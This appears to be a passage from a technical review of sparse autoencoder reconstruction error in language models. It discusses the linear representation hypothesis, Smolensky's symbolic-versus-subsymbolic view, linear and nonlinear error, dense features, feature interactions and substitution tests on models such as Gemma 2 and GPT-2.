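- **Weak hypothesis:** some or many of the features a network uses are directions.
- **Strong hypothesis:** all of them, or the vast majority, are directions.

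He thinks the evidence for the weak hypothesis is good, and that the strong one is much more speculative. Finding thousands of directions with clear meanings supports the weak hypothesis directly, but it supports the strong one much less, because researchers who look for directions will miss any features that are not directions.

If only the weak hypothesis is true, we have no reason to expect the error to disappear, since the network may represent some things in a form that an autoencoder isn't designed to detect. If the strong hypothesis is true, a persistent error needs another explanation, such as a dictionary that is too small or a flaw in training.

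The strong hypothesis still doesn't imply that people can understand the features. Smith's example is a loop counter, which a program increases by one each time it repeats a step. A network might use a direction for such a counter, but the counter would not correspond to anything in the text, and nobody could interpret it without knowing the procedure it belongs to. The strong hypothesis leads to a complete description in concepts only if every direction also has a single meaning that people can understand on its own, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption. Together, the hypothesis and the assumption imply that a large enough catalog of features would describe the whole computation, and this is the view that conflicts most directly with Smolensky's.

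The features a network uses also need not add up to its activation. A network might represent each of several hundred cities as a mixture of a few properties, such as population and latitude. One part of the network detects Lima's direction to recall facts about Lima, while another reads off the population of whatever city is present. "Lima" and "population" are both directions that the network uses as features. But the vector for Lima already includes Lima's population, so adding the two vectors would count the population twice. An autoencoder could reconstruct the activation perfectly from the cities alone or from the properties alone, but either way it would leave out features that the network uses.

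Smith's deeper objection is that a network can know something without representing it anywhere. He takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a formula in a spreadsheet, from tacit ones, which are only dispositions to behave in a certain way. A chess player might look up a stored rule about how knights move, but something has to apply that rule. If this always required another stored rule, the process would never end, so at some point the system must behave correctly without consulting one. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero, which may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. The preference is easy to find in the program, but the program may not represent the reasons for it anywhere.

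Tacit knowledge fits well with the 1988 framework, in which a network's knowledge lies in its connection strengths, or weights. Reconstruction error cannot measure this knowledge because it compares a list of features with an activation, which contains only the results of applying the weights.

Smith was still using sparse autoencoders in his own work, and he thought they could be useful as long as some combination of the weak hypothesis and superposition was true. But his doubts about the strong hypothesis grew, and he wrote in a later review of the post that he should have titled it with "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

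### Is a transformer the kind of system he had in mind?

Smolensky was writing about the intuitive processor in people and animals, whereas a transformer is an artificial network trained to predict text. His argument from nonlinearity still applies, because transformers are also nonlinear and the argument doesn't depend on the units being in a brain.

Smolensky's definition of a concept is harder to apply to language models, because it refers to what people consciously use for a task, and people don't consciously predict the next token as a language model does. Researchers who label features instead borrow concepts from the subject of the text. In a person, the conscious concepts and the intuitive processing belong to the same mind, so a mismatch between them is a fact about that mind. In a transformer, a mismatch might mean that the network can't be described exactly in concepts, or only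 that its concepts differ from ours. Smolensky's hypothesis predicts imprecision in both cases, but the imprecision would be a fundamental property of networks only in the first.

The mathematics is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Hypothesis (8a) describes a network whose state changes continuously according to a differential equation, while a transformer computes in a fixed number of separate layers. But Smolensky noted that modelers usually approximate the differential equation in small steps of time. If $f$ gives the rate of change of the state $a$, and each step lasts $\Delta t$, then

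$$a(t + \Delta t) \approx a(t) + \Delta t\, f(a(t))$$

The layers of a transformer update the residual stream in a similar way:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

$x_l$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens at layer $l$, and $F_l$ for what the layer adds to them. In both cases, the new state is the old state plus a term computed from the old state.

Transformers don't fully match Smolensky's description. His equation uses the same connection strengths at every moment, whereas each transformer layer normally has its own weights. MLP layers closely resemble the networks he discussed most, but attention layers differ because they recompute, for each text, how strongly one token's vector influences another's. However, Smolensky offered the networks he discussed most only as an example, and he thought it was too early to commit to a precise specification.

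### What Smolensky now thinks about transformers

Smolensky has since worked on this question himself, and his results support parts of two of the positions he described in 1988. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examines in-context learning, which language models do well. The model picks up a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt shows how to turn "the program was translated by a compiler" into the logical form "translated (a compiler, the program)", a model can do the same for a new sentence about a dog and a cat. The researchers wanted to know how a transformer could do this even with meaningless strings of symbols, where knowledge of English is no help.

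They wrote the procedure as a production system, a list of rules that each carry out an action when a condition holds. They then built compilers that translate such programs into the weights of a slightly modified transformer. The resulting network runs the program precisely, and its designers know what every unit and connection contributes. They also proved that their programming language is Turing universal, so in principle it can express any computation a computer can perform.

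These networks are implementations of symbolic programs, so the view that Smolensky wanted to reject in 1988 is true of them. The transformer architecture therefore does not guarantee that symbolic descriptions will be approximate. That depends on what training produces, which Smolensky and colleagues left open. They wrote that if trained language models turn out to use the same mechanisms, symbolic theory will have been vindicated.

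McCoy and colleagues, a group of four that includes Smolensky, went on to look inside trained networks. Their starting point was a weakness in the idea that an activation is a sum of concepts. Adding vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total in any order, so the sum can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". A scheme that Smolensky developed around 1990, the tensor product representation, solves this by multiplying each element, or filler, by a vector for its position, or role. In the simplest case, let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). In general, with filler vectors $f_i$ and role vectors $r_i$, the representation is

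$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ turn the result into a vector of the right size.

The researchers chose a set of roles, trained a formula of this kind to match a network's activations, and replaced the activations with the formula's output. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, they did this for the task input at every layer, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar. With the best set of roles, the model did almost as well as with its own activations. The largest average drop in accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic. They could also edit the structure. For example, they changed the role of "polite" so that the model responded to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. The success rate averaged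 90.3% over 31 kinds of edit.

McCoy and colleagues see this as evidence for "limitivism", their name for Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approach symbolic systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. They don't commit to a view on which limit matters.

Their case for approximation is weaker than their case for symbolic structure. If an edit fails 10% of the time, the network may not be exactly symbolic, or the researchers, who chose the roles by hand, may have chosen slightly wrong ones. Their more striking evidence comes from a separate network they trained to recover a sentence from the vector at its final period. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it succeeded 71% of the time with the real vectors and 96% with the symbolic approximations, although it had trained only on the real ones. They infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of a clean symbolic structure.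 That is plausible, but the formula builds its approximation from the words of the sentence, so it may also restore information that the model's own vector had partly lost.

The researchers acknowledge that someone could write a short symbolic program that performs each of the six tasks perfectly. They suspect that most uses of natural language are different because they also require fuzzy statistical judgments. In 1988 Smolensky expected symbolic descriptions to fit well where people apply explicit rules and only roughly elsewhere, so a close fit on arithmetic and logic is consistent with his view. Ordinary conversation or prose would be a harder test for symbolic descriptions.

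Their results also suggest that a sparse autoencoder feature is less than a full symbol. A list of active features doesn't by itself show which concept fills which role. An autoencoder could have separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would then need a feature for every pairing of concept and role. One of the experiments used lists drawn from 300 nouns, with 12 possible roles. Representing every pairing separately would require 3,600 vectors, whereas the tensor product formula needs 300 vectors for nouns and 12 for roles, plus the shared $W$ and $b$.

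To find out which method networks use, the researchers withheld some pairings when fitting the formula and then tested the formula on those pairings. If the network stored each pairing separately, the formula would match the unfamiliar fillers to their roles no better than chance, which is one in six for three fillers. It did substantially better than that in almost every case, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. So these networks seem to combine fillers and roles systematically, perhaps alongside features of the kind an autoencoder finds. A sparse autoencoder might then leave a large error on an activation that has a good symbolic description, because that description is a structure and the autoencoder can represent the activation only as a list of features.

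## What does the reconstruction error contain?

In publicly available dictionaries, the reconstruction error typically accounts for a fifth to a third of the variance of the activations. The table covers one layer of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and three layers of one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Layer | Width | Features per token | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 16,384 | about 60 | 0.31 |
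| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 131,072 | about 60 | 0.25 |
| Qwen | 7 | 65,536 | 50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | 7 | 65,536 | 100 | 0.21 |
| Qwen | 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Qwen | 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 0.28 |
| Qwen | 30 | 65,536 | 50 | 0.28 |
| Qwen | 30 | 65,536 | 100 | 0.24 |

Delisle and Tan measured the Qwen figures on Qwen Scope, a 2026 release. They excluded the 0.8% of activations with extremely large values because Qwen Scope's developers had removed such activations during training. With those activations included, the layer 7 dictionary that uses 50 features has an FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than always outputting the mean.

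The Gemma figures are points on a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to Gemma Scope, Google's collection of public dictionaries. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the curve. It also reports that Anthropic's dictionaries for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

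Even for a single dictionary, the FVU can change a lot with the text. A public dictionary for layer 6 of Pythia-160M (width 32,768, 32 features per token) has an FVU of 0.02 on passages of 128 tokens and 0.12 on passages of 2,049 tokens. One direction, which the dictionary reconstructs very well, accounts for 88% of the variance in the short passages but only 33% in the long ones. Outside that direction, Delisle and Tan found nearly the same FVU for both lengths, 0.19 and 0.18.

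### Predicting the error from the activation

If the error were random noise, the activation wouldn't help predict it. Engels and colleagues tested whether it does for 329 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the language models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and ignored the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit their predictors and the rest to test them.

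They began with the size of the error. For each autoencoder, they looked for a vector $a$ such that

$$a \cdot x \approx \|\text{error}(x)\|^2$$

(leaving out a constant term). They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Most scores were between 0.70 and 0.95, but they were lower in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the number of active features, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

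Missing features would explain why this works. Suppose an autoencoder lacks two features whose vectors $y_1$ and $y_2$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to every other feature's vector. When present, the first always has strength 2 and the second always has strength 3. The squared error is then 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. If $a = 2y_1 + 3y_2$, then $a \cdot x$ equals the squared error in each case. If the vectors overlapped or the strengths varied, the prediction would be only approximate.

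A high score could have other causes, though. Perhaps the autoencoder does badly on computer code for some unrelated reason, and the activation has a direction that marks text as code. A linear model could then use that direction to predict large errors on code, even if the dictionary contained every feature. So the result is consistent with missing features but doesn't prove that any are missing.

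Larger autoencoders also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on each token by a single constant predicts a larger autoencoder's squared error well.

### Linear error, nonlinear error and absent features

Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error vector itself, including its direction. This takes a matrix $B$ instead of a vector, again with a constant that we can leave out. It splits every activation into three parts:

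$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\text{error}(x) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The linear error is the best linear prediction of the error from the activation, and the nonlinear error is the rest of the error. For instance, if activations had three coordinates and the dictionary could reconstruct only the first two, the error would always be the third coordinate. A matrix that keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero would predict this error perfectly, so the nonlinear error would be zero.

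The $R^2$ for real error vectors ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it was lower for wider dictionaries and for those that used more features per token. $B$ does more than correct the length of reconstructions, which in Gemma Scope are about 10% shorter than the original activations. The cosine of the angle between the linear error and the activation was around 0.5, whereas it would be close to 1 if $B$ only corrected length.

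Engels and colleagues summarize the result by saying that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues point out that these scores are averages over coordinates, which needn't equal the share of the error's total variance that the prediction explains. Suppose the error has two coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and a prediction has an $R^2$ of 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The average is 0.5, but the prediction explains only 2.6 out of 10, or 26%, of the total variance.

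Engels and colleagues conclude that the linear error contains absent features, which a wider dictionary would learn but the current one hasn't. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total error falls as the dictionary gets wider if the number of features per token stays the same, while the nonlinear error remains roughly constant. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from a reduction in the linear error.

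The Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 vectors has an FVU of about 0.31, split about equally between linear and nonlinear error, or roughly 0.16 each. The fitted curve levels off near 0.19. If the curve is right, an extremely wide dictionary would remove about 0.12 of the error, which is the estimate for absent features. The nonlinear 0.16 and about 0.03 of linear error would remain.

Nobody has observed these absent features in the error directly, and the estimate depends on extending two trends beyond the data. The nonlinear error was also less constant at four other layers, two in each Gemma model, where it fell somewhat as width increased, though there were too few autoencoders at those layers to be sure. Some of the vectors that a wider dictionary adds are also more specific versions of features that the smaller dictionary already had, rather than new features.

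The absent features are probably rare. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Autoencoders with the same number of vectors explained 71% of the variance but closely matched only 7% to 9% of the directions, and almost all of those matched were among the most frequent.

### Do the two parts differ?

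If the linear error contains absent features and the nonlinear error contains something else, the two should behave differently. Engels and colleagues tested this in four ways.

They first tried to predict the squared length of each part from the activation, as they had done for the whole error. Their predictions were notably less accurate for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. They could predict the length of the whole activation almost perfectly, and they took this as support for the idea that activations are sums of features. But the activation includes the nonlinear error, so accurate prediction doesn't rule out a substantial part that isn't made of features.

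For the second test, they took the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, which has 16,384 vectors and uses about 60 features per token, and trained a new autoencoder on each part of it. The autoencoder for the linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one for the nonlinear error reached 0.59. Both scores are poor compared with those of autoencoders trained on ordinary activations.

The third test was whether the new features could be interpreted. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each of 1,000 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, then used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. It did about 5 percentage points better on features from the linear error than on features from the nonlinear error.

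Finally, they replaced the activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much of the added downstream loss this removed. Each part removed about as much as expected from its size, though the linear error may have removed slightly more. So the network uses the nonlinear error too, or at least predicts worse without it.

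These tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear errors differ in degree. If the nonlinear error contained no features, the autoencoder trained on it should have done much worse than the other one, and the features it learned should have been much harder to describe. The second and third tests used the errors of only one dictionary, so the 5-point gap might not appear with other dictionaries.

Engels and colleagues propose a simple model of where the parts come from. Suppose an activation is a sum of $N$ features, with strengths $w_i$ and vectors $y_i$, plus a dense remainder that can't be written as a sum of a few directions. The autoencoder learns the $m$ most common features, but gets their strengths and vectors slightly wrong ($\hat w_i$ and $\hat y_i$). The error is then

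$$\text{error}(x) = \text{Dense}(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_i y_i - \hat w_i \hat y_i\right) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} w_i y_i$$

The middle term is error that the autoencoder itself introduces, and the last term consists of absent features. They hypothesize that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense remainder, while the autoencoder introduces most of the nonlinear error.

To test whether linear prediction can separate these sources, they needed activations with known contents, so they used an autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sums of known features, as activations. They imitated absent features by disabling parts of the dictionary, a dense remainder by adding random noise to the input, and the autoencoder's own error by adding noise to the output. The method's estimate of the dense remainder had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and its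 estimate of the autoencoder's own error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output.

The method failed on more artificial data. They built activations from 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions and made "reconstructions" by leaving some of those vectors out. The error then consisted entirely of absent features, so none of it should have been nonlinear. The method still found nonlinear error, and the amount depended on how many vectors they had left out. They suggest that random vectors represent real features poorly. That may be so, but the failure shows that absent features can be counted as nonlinear error when many vectors overlap, as superposition implies they do.

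They also looked for the nonlinear error's source in other parts of the network. Reconstructions of the attention layer's output, the MLP layer's output and the previous layer's residual stream each predicted between 4% and 14% of it. The autoencoder's own reconstruction of the same activation predicted 50%, but they caution that this figure may be misleading. The nonlinear error is defined as $x - \text{SAE}(x) - Bx$, so predicting it from $\text{SAE}(x)$ is partly circular. In a separate test, a better method of choosing features hardly changed the nonlinear error.

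### Is the linear part conceptual?

Whether we can predict a vector linearly has little to do with whether anyone can say what it means. A linear map can predict any activation perfectly from itself, even if no one can interpret it. So we can't assume that concepts could describe the linear error but not the nonlinear error.

For Gemma 2 9B, the matrix $B$ is 3,584 by 3,584, with about 12.8 million entries. Each entry is the weight given to one component of the activation in predicting one component of the error. This is a description in terms of units, which Smolensky thought could be exact. The linear error may contain features that people would recognize, but we would still have to find them. It may also contain a dense remainder that can't be described in words.

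The nonlinear error could contain ordinary concepts. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for coffee and sets it to zero when its strength is below 0.5. A passing mention of coffee gives the feature a strength of 0.4, and a paragraph about coffee gives it a strength of 2. The autoencoder omits the passing mention, which leaves an error of 0.4 in the direction of coffee, and reconstructs the paragraph without error. All of this error is about coffee, but part of it is nonlinear, because a linear function that predicts an error of 0.4 at a strength of 0.4 must also predict an error of 2 at a strength of 2, where the true error is zero.

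### Dense features

The model of Engels and colleagues includes a dense remainder, which is a guess about what the network's activations contain. Some evidence for dense information comes from features that dictionaries learn. Training favors features that are rarely active, but most dictionaries include some that are active on a large share of tokens. Researchers had wondered whether these dense features were just artifacts of training.

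Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether autoencoders produce dense features, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, regardless of what is in the network's activations. Using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they deleted every direction the dense features covered from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as usual. The dense features therefore reflect something in the activations, because an autoencoder that was prone to producing them anyway would have done so in both cases.

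Many of them come in pairs with nearly opposite vectors. Strengths can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to cover both directions along a line. The team also worked out what some of them do:

- Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
- Some make the next token more or less likely to begin with a particular letter. At layer 25, these make up 20% of the dense features.
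- Some lie in directions with little direct effect on which token the network predicts. At least one pair of these affects how confident the network is in its prediction.
- Some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".

We can describe these features in words, but a reader wouldn't consciously use most of them. For example, someone reading a paragraph rarely thinks about how many tokens have passed since it began. So these features look more like Smolensky's subsymbols than his concepts. Sun and colleagues say they have explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are blends of several sparser ones.

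One group raises a problem that a smaller error wouldn't solve. In the middle layers, the meaning of some pairs of features seems to change with the text. In one passage, one feature of a pair was active on facts about casinos and the other on a search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. When the team strengthened one feature of such a pair, the network's text often shifted toward what that feature stood for in that passage. A second language model judged which feature each continuation matched. It couldn't decide in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same passage, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages.

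This is a little like Smolensky's coffee example, where the pattern for the same concept changed with the context, except that here the same vector represents different concepts in different contexts. If a list of active features includes one of these pairs, we can't tell which concept is present unless we also know the passage.

Dense features that a dictionary has learned are part of the reconstruction, not the error, but they show that some of what the network represents is not sparse. Whether such information ends up in the error depends on how many directions it occupies. Position in a paragraph may need only one line, which two features can cover. If information is spread evenly over thousands of directions, an autoencoder that can use only 50 or 100 features at a time will miss most of it.

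*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for a dictionary of perpendicular vectors. If variation is spread evenly over $D$ directions and an autoencoder keeps the $K$ strongest features, it recovers at most a fraction of that variation on the order of $K \log D / D$. For fixed $K$, this fraction approaches zero as $D$ grows. If Gaussian variation were spread evenly over all 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the 50 largest coordinates would contain about 11% of its squared length, and the other 89% would go into the error.

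The theorem shows that a sparse autoencoder would miss such variation, whether it is meaningless noise or something the network uses. It does not show how much of this variation real activations contain.

### Interactions between features

Another proposal is that the error contains information about how features combine. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that an activation encodes both which concepts are present and what they mean together. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. On this view, a sum of separate features does not capture this difference.

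The contact between coffee and cup is an interaction of this kind, and Smolensky's context-free pattern for coffee left it out. If networks represent such interactions and a dictionary has no vectors for them, the interactions must end up in the reconstruction error.

Claflin tested the idea on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B. He trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features, then a second model that tried to predict the autoencoder's error from its features. This second model has a linear part, which adds a fixed vector for each feature in proportion to its strength, and a nonlinear part based on products of strengths:

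$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i \odot v_j)\, z_i z_j$$

Each $v_i$ is a list of 300 numbers that the model learns for feature $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product $z_i z_j$ is zero unless both features are active, so this part can represent what two features mean together. The model then turns the resulting 300 numbers into a correction to the reconstruction.

The combined system reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the linear part and only 4.5% from the nonlinear part. If the improvement divides in the same proportion, products of features account for about 1% of the original error.

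The linear part isn't evidence for interactions. If it adds a vector $u_i$ for every active feature $i$, then

$$\sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_i z_i u_i = \sum_i z_i (d_i + u_i)$$

which is the output of an ordinary autoencoder with different dictionary vectors. Claflin himself suggests that the linear part may be capturing combinations that a much larger autoencoder could learn.

When he trained all the parts together from the start, the reconstruction error was 41.3% lower than for an autoencoder alone. He also measured how much the network's output probabilities changed when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. So the nonlinear part captures something that affects the network's predictions, but the linear part also captures nearly all of it.

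His most direct evidence for interactions is an experiment on formality and emotion. He trained another autoencoder on the nonlinear part, which gave him 7,500 "integration features", and picked the one that responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion between texts. He then changed its strength and measured the effect on the network's scores for four groups of words, such as "therefore" for formal and neutral, and "totally" for casual and emotional. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (p = 0.027). A second integration feature, chosen because it hadn't responded to these differences, produced no such pattern.

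That is modest support for a broad claim, because it comes from one selected feature in one layer of one fairly small model, and a p-value of 0.027 is not strong. Claflin also couldn't work out what the integration features meant. The tokens that activated them most strongly were usually words like "that" or punctuation marks. He trained the joint system on only 5 million tokens, whereas Shi and colleagues list two recent studies that used 500 million for a single dictionary, so some of the gains might disappear with longer training.

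Even if networks represent many interactions, some of these could end up in the reconstruction instead of the error. Training for sparsity can give a combination its own feature, as in Smith's example of colored shapes, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this can happen when the parts often occur together. The reconstruction then includes the interaction. Interactions between concepts that rarely occur together are more likely to stay in the error, because giving each one a vector would reduce the training loss only slightly.

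If some of the error consists of interactions between nameable concepts, a conceptual description could in principle include an extra entry for each pair, but 50,000 features form about 1.25 billion pairs. Claflin's model avoids listing them by computing every interaction from 300 numbers it learns for each feature. Nobody knows what those numbers mean, so the description becomes short enough to use only by returning to a level below concepts.

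## How much does the network's behaviour depend on the error?

In the substitution test, researchers replace the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it to find out whether the network depends on what the reconstruction leaves out. They change nothing else, so any difference in the predictions comes from the missing error.

They measure the difference in two ways. One is the rise in next-token loss. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities before and after the swap. If the network originally gave token $t$ the probability $p_t$ and now gives it $q_t$, then

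$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

which is zero only if no probability has changed. The KL divergence catches changes that the loss can miss. Suppose the next word is "tea", and the network gives 0.2 to "tea", 0.7 to "coffee" and 0.1 to "water". After the swap it gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The loss is 1.61 both times, because it depends only on "tea", but the KL divergence is 1.17.

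### What does a rise in loss mean?

A rise in loss of 0.2 doesn't mean much to most people. Many researchers have therefore reported the percentage of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the downstream loss, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting every number in the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream removes nearly everything the earlier layers have computed, so the loss becomes enormous and even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues make this objection even though their dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this measure.

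The preferred measure in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" is the computation needed to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the network running on the reconstruction. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

It may seem odd that 98.2% and 10% can describe the same autoencoder. Some invented numbers show how. Say the original loss is 2, zeroing the activation raises it to 12, and the loss of models in this family is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computation used in training. A model trained with a tenth of the computation would have a loss of $2 \times 10^{0.05}$, or about 2.24. If the reconstruction also gives 2.24, the loss recovered is

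$$\frac{12 - 2.24}{12 - 2} \approx 97.6\%$$

The same rise of 0.24 is tiny compared with the damage from zeroing a layer and large compared with what extra training buys.

The second comparison seems more informative, since doing better than a broken GPT-4 is a low standard for a description of GPT-4. But it can also mislead, because loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a modest rise in loss always translates into a large loss of computation. The 10% also doesn't mean that GPT-4 starts to act like a smaller model, because two models can have the same average loss and make different mistakes. And Gao and colleagues replaced the activation at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, on passages of 64 tokens.

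### Is the error worse than random noise?

Replacing an activation with any nearby vector will do some harm. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, asked whether the reconstruction does more harm than its distance from the activation would suggest. For each activation in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, he substituted a random point as far from the activation as the reconstruction was.

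In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions much more than the random point did, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee checked that the gap did not come from the reconstructed vectors being too short. He also tested whether it arose because the autoencoder makes similar mistakes on neighboring tokens, which add up, while random changes cancel out. When he replaced only one token's activation, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much harm to the prediction at that token as the random point did.

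He concluded that autoencoders make systematic errors, and that reducing the error further might not make the autoencoders more faithful to the network. He could not say what the errors had in common. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random point, but others did far more, with no obvious pattern in the tokens.

The weakness of this experiment is its comparison with a random point. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and there is no reason to expect the network to respond to directions along which they never vary. If later layers responded to only 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream, a random change would have, on average, about 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions. An error made of missing features could lie entirely within them, and would then do much more harm than a random change of the same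 length simply because it contains information the network uses.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that the effect of moving one of GPT-2's activations in a random direction depends on how that direction is chosen. They generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, where the covariance describes how much activations vary in each direction. Moving an activation towards one of these affected GPT-2's output much more than moving it in a completely random direction.

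Their comparison had a flaw of its own, as Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later showed. Moving from $x$ towards another activation means adding some of the other activation and subtracting some of $x$, and the subtraction does a good deal of harm by itself. So Lee and Heimersheim took two other activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and moved $x$ along the difference between them:

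$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\|x_1 - x_2\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of the change, which can be set equal to the length of the reconstruction error. If activations are sums of features, this difference consists of real features, some added and some subtracted.

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment and reproduced his original result, but at layer 6 the new random changes did about as much harm as the reconstruction. At other layers, the harm from these changes was generally closer to the reconstruction's than the harm from Gurnee's random points had been. The match varied considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. Heimersheim also added a note to his earlier report saying that he was less confident in its results about directions.

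So a better baseline removes the effect at some layers and only shrinks it at others. Even where it removes the effect completely, the error does about as much damage as mixing in pieces of activations from unrelated text. If the error were noise that doesn't affect the network's behaviour, it should have behaved like Gurnee's random points, and it clearly doesn't. Engels and colleagues found that restoring either the linear or the nonlinear error reduces the loss, which is further evidence that the error affects the network's behaviour.

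Networks do tolerate some imprecision. In another experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations in an early layer of GPT-2 towards random ones and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A rotation of that size moves the vector by about two-thirds of its length. When they started from a randomly generated activation instead, the output changed almost at once. They suspect that the tolerance around real activations comes from superposition. Overlapping features interfere slightly with one another, and a network that relies on them needs some way to suppress the interference.

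Plateaus could help anyone who wants to describe a network in concepts, since a slightly wrong description might lead to exactly the same behavior. But a list of dictionary features doesn't seem to be enough to produce a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations built from features. Copying the statistics and geometry of real features made the artificial activations behave more like real ones, but they still lacked the plateaus. Real activations apparently have some further property that affects the network's behavior, which the study does not identify.

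### Training on the output instead

Gao and colleagues found that widening the dictionary at the same sparsity reduces both the squared error and the downstream loss in a regular way. Other changes to the autoencoder can alter the relationship between the two. For example, TopK autoencoders had a lower downstream loss than other kinds with the same squared error.

A reconstruction with a larger error can affect the network's behaviour less. Suppose that later layers use only the first number of the activation (3, 4) from the earlier example. The reconstruction (3, 0) has a squared error of 16 but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, while (2, 4) has a squared error of only 1 but changes it. Ordinary training still pushes the autoencoder towards (2, 4), because its squared error is smaller.

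In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to preserve the network's predictions. They kept the L1 penalty for sparsity but replaced the squared error with the KL divergence between the network's predictions with and without the reconstruction. They kept the network's weights fixed. They then compared three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raise the network's loss by similar amounts. Without an autoencoder, the network's loss on the same text is 3.139.

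| Training | Active features per token | Features ever active | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end autoencoder needs only 40% as many active features to do as well as the ordinary one, so much of what the ordinary autoencoder captures must make little difference to GPT-2's predictions. Braun and colleagues also trained ordinary autoencoders with a larger dictionary or twice as much text, but neither change noticeably closed the gap. However, end-to-end training takes two to three and a half times as long.

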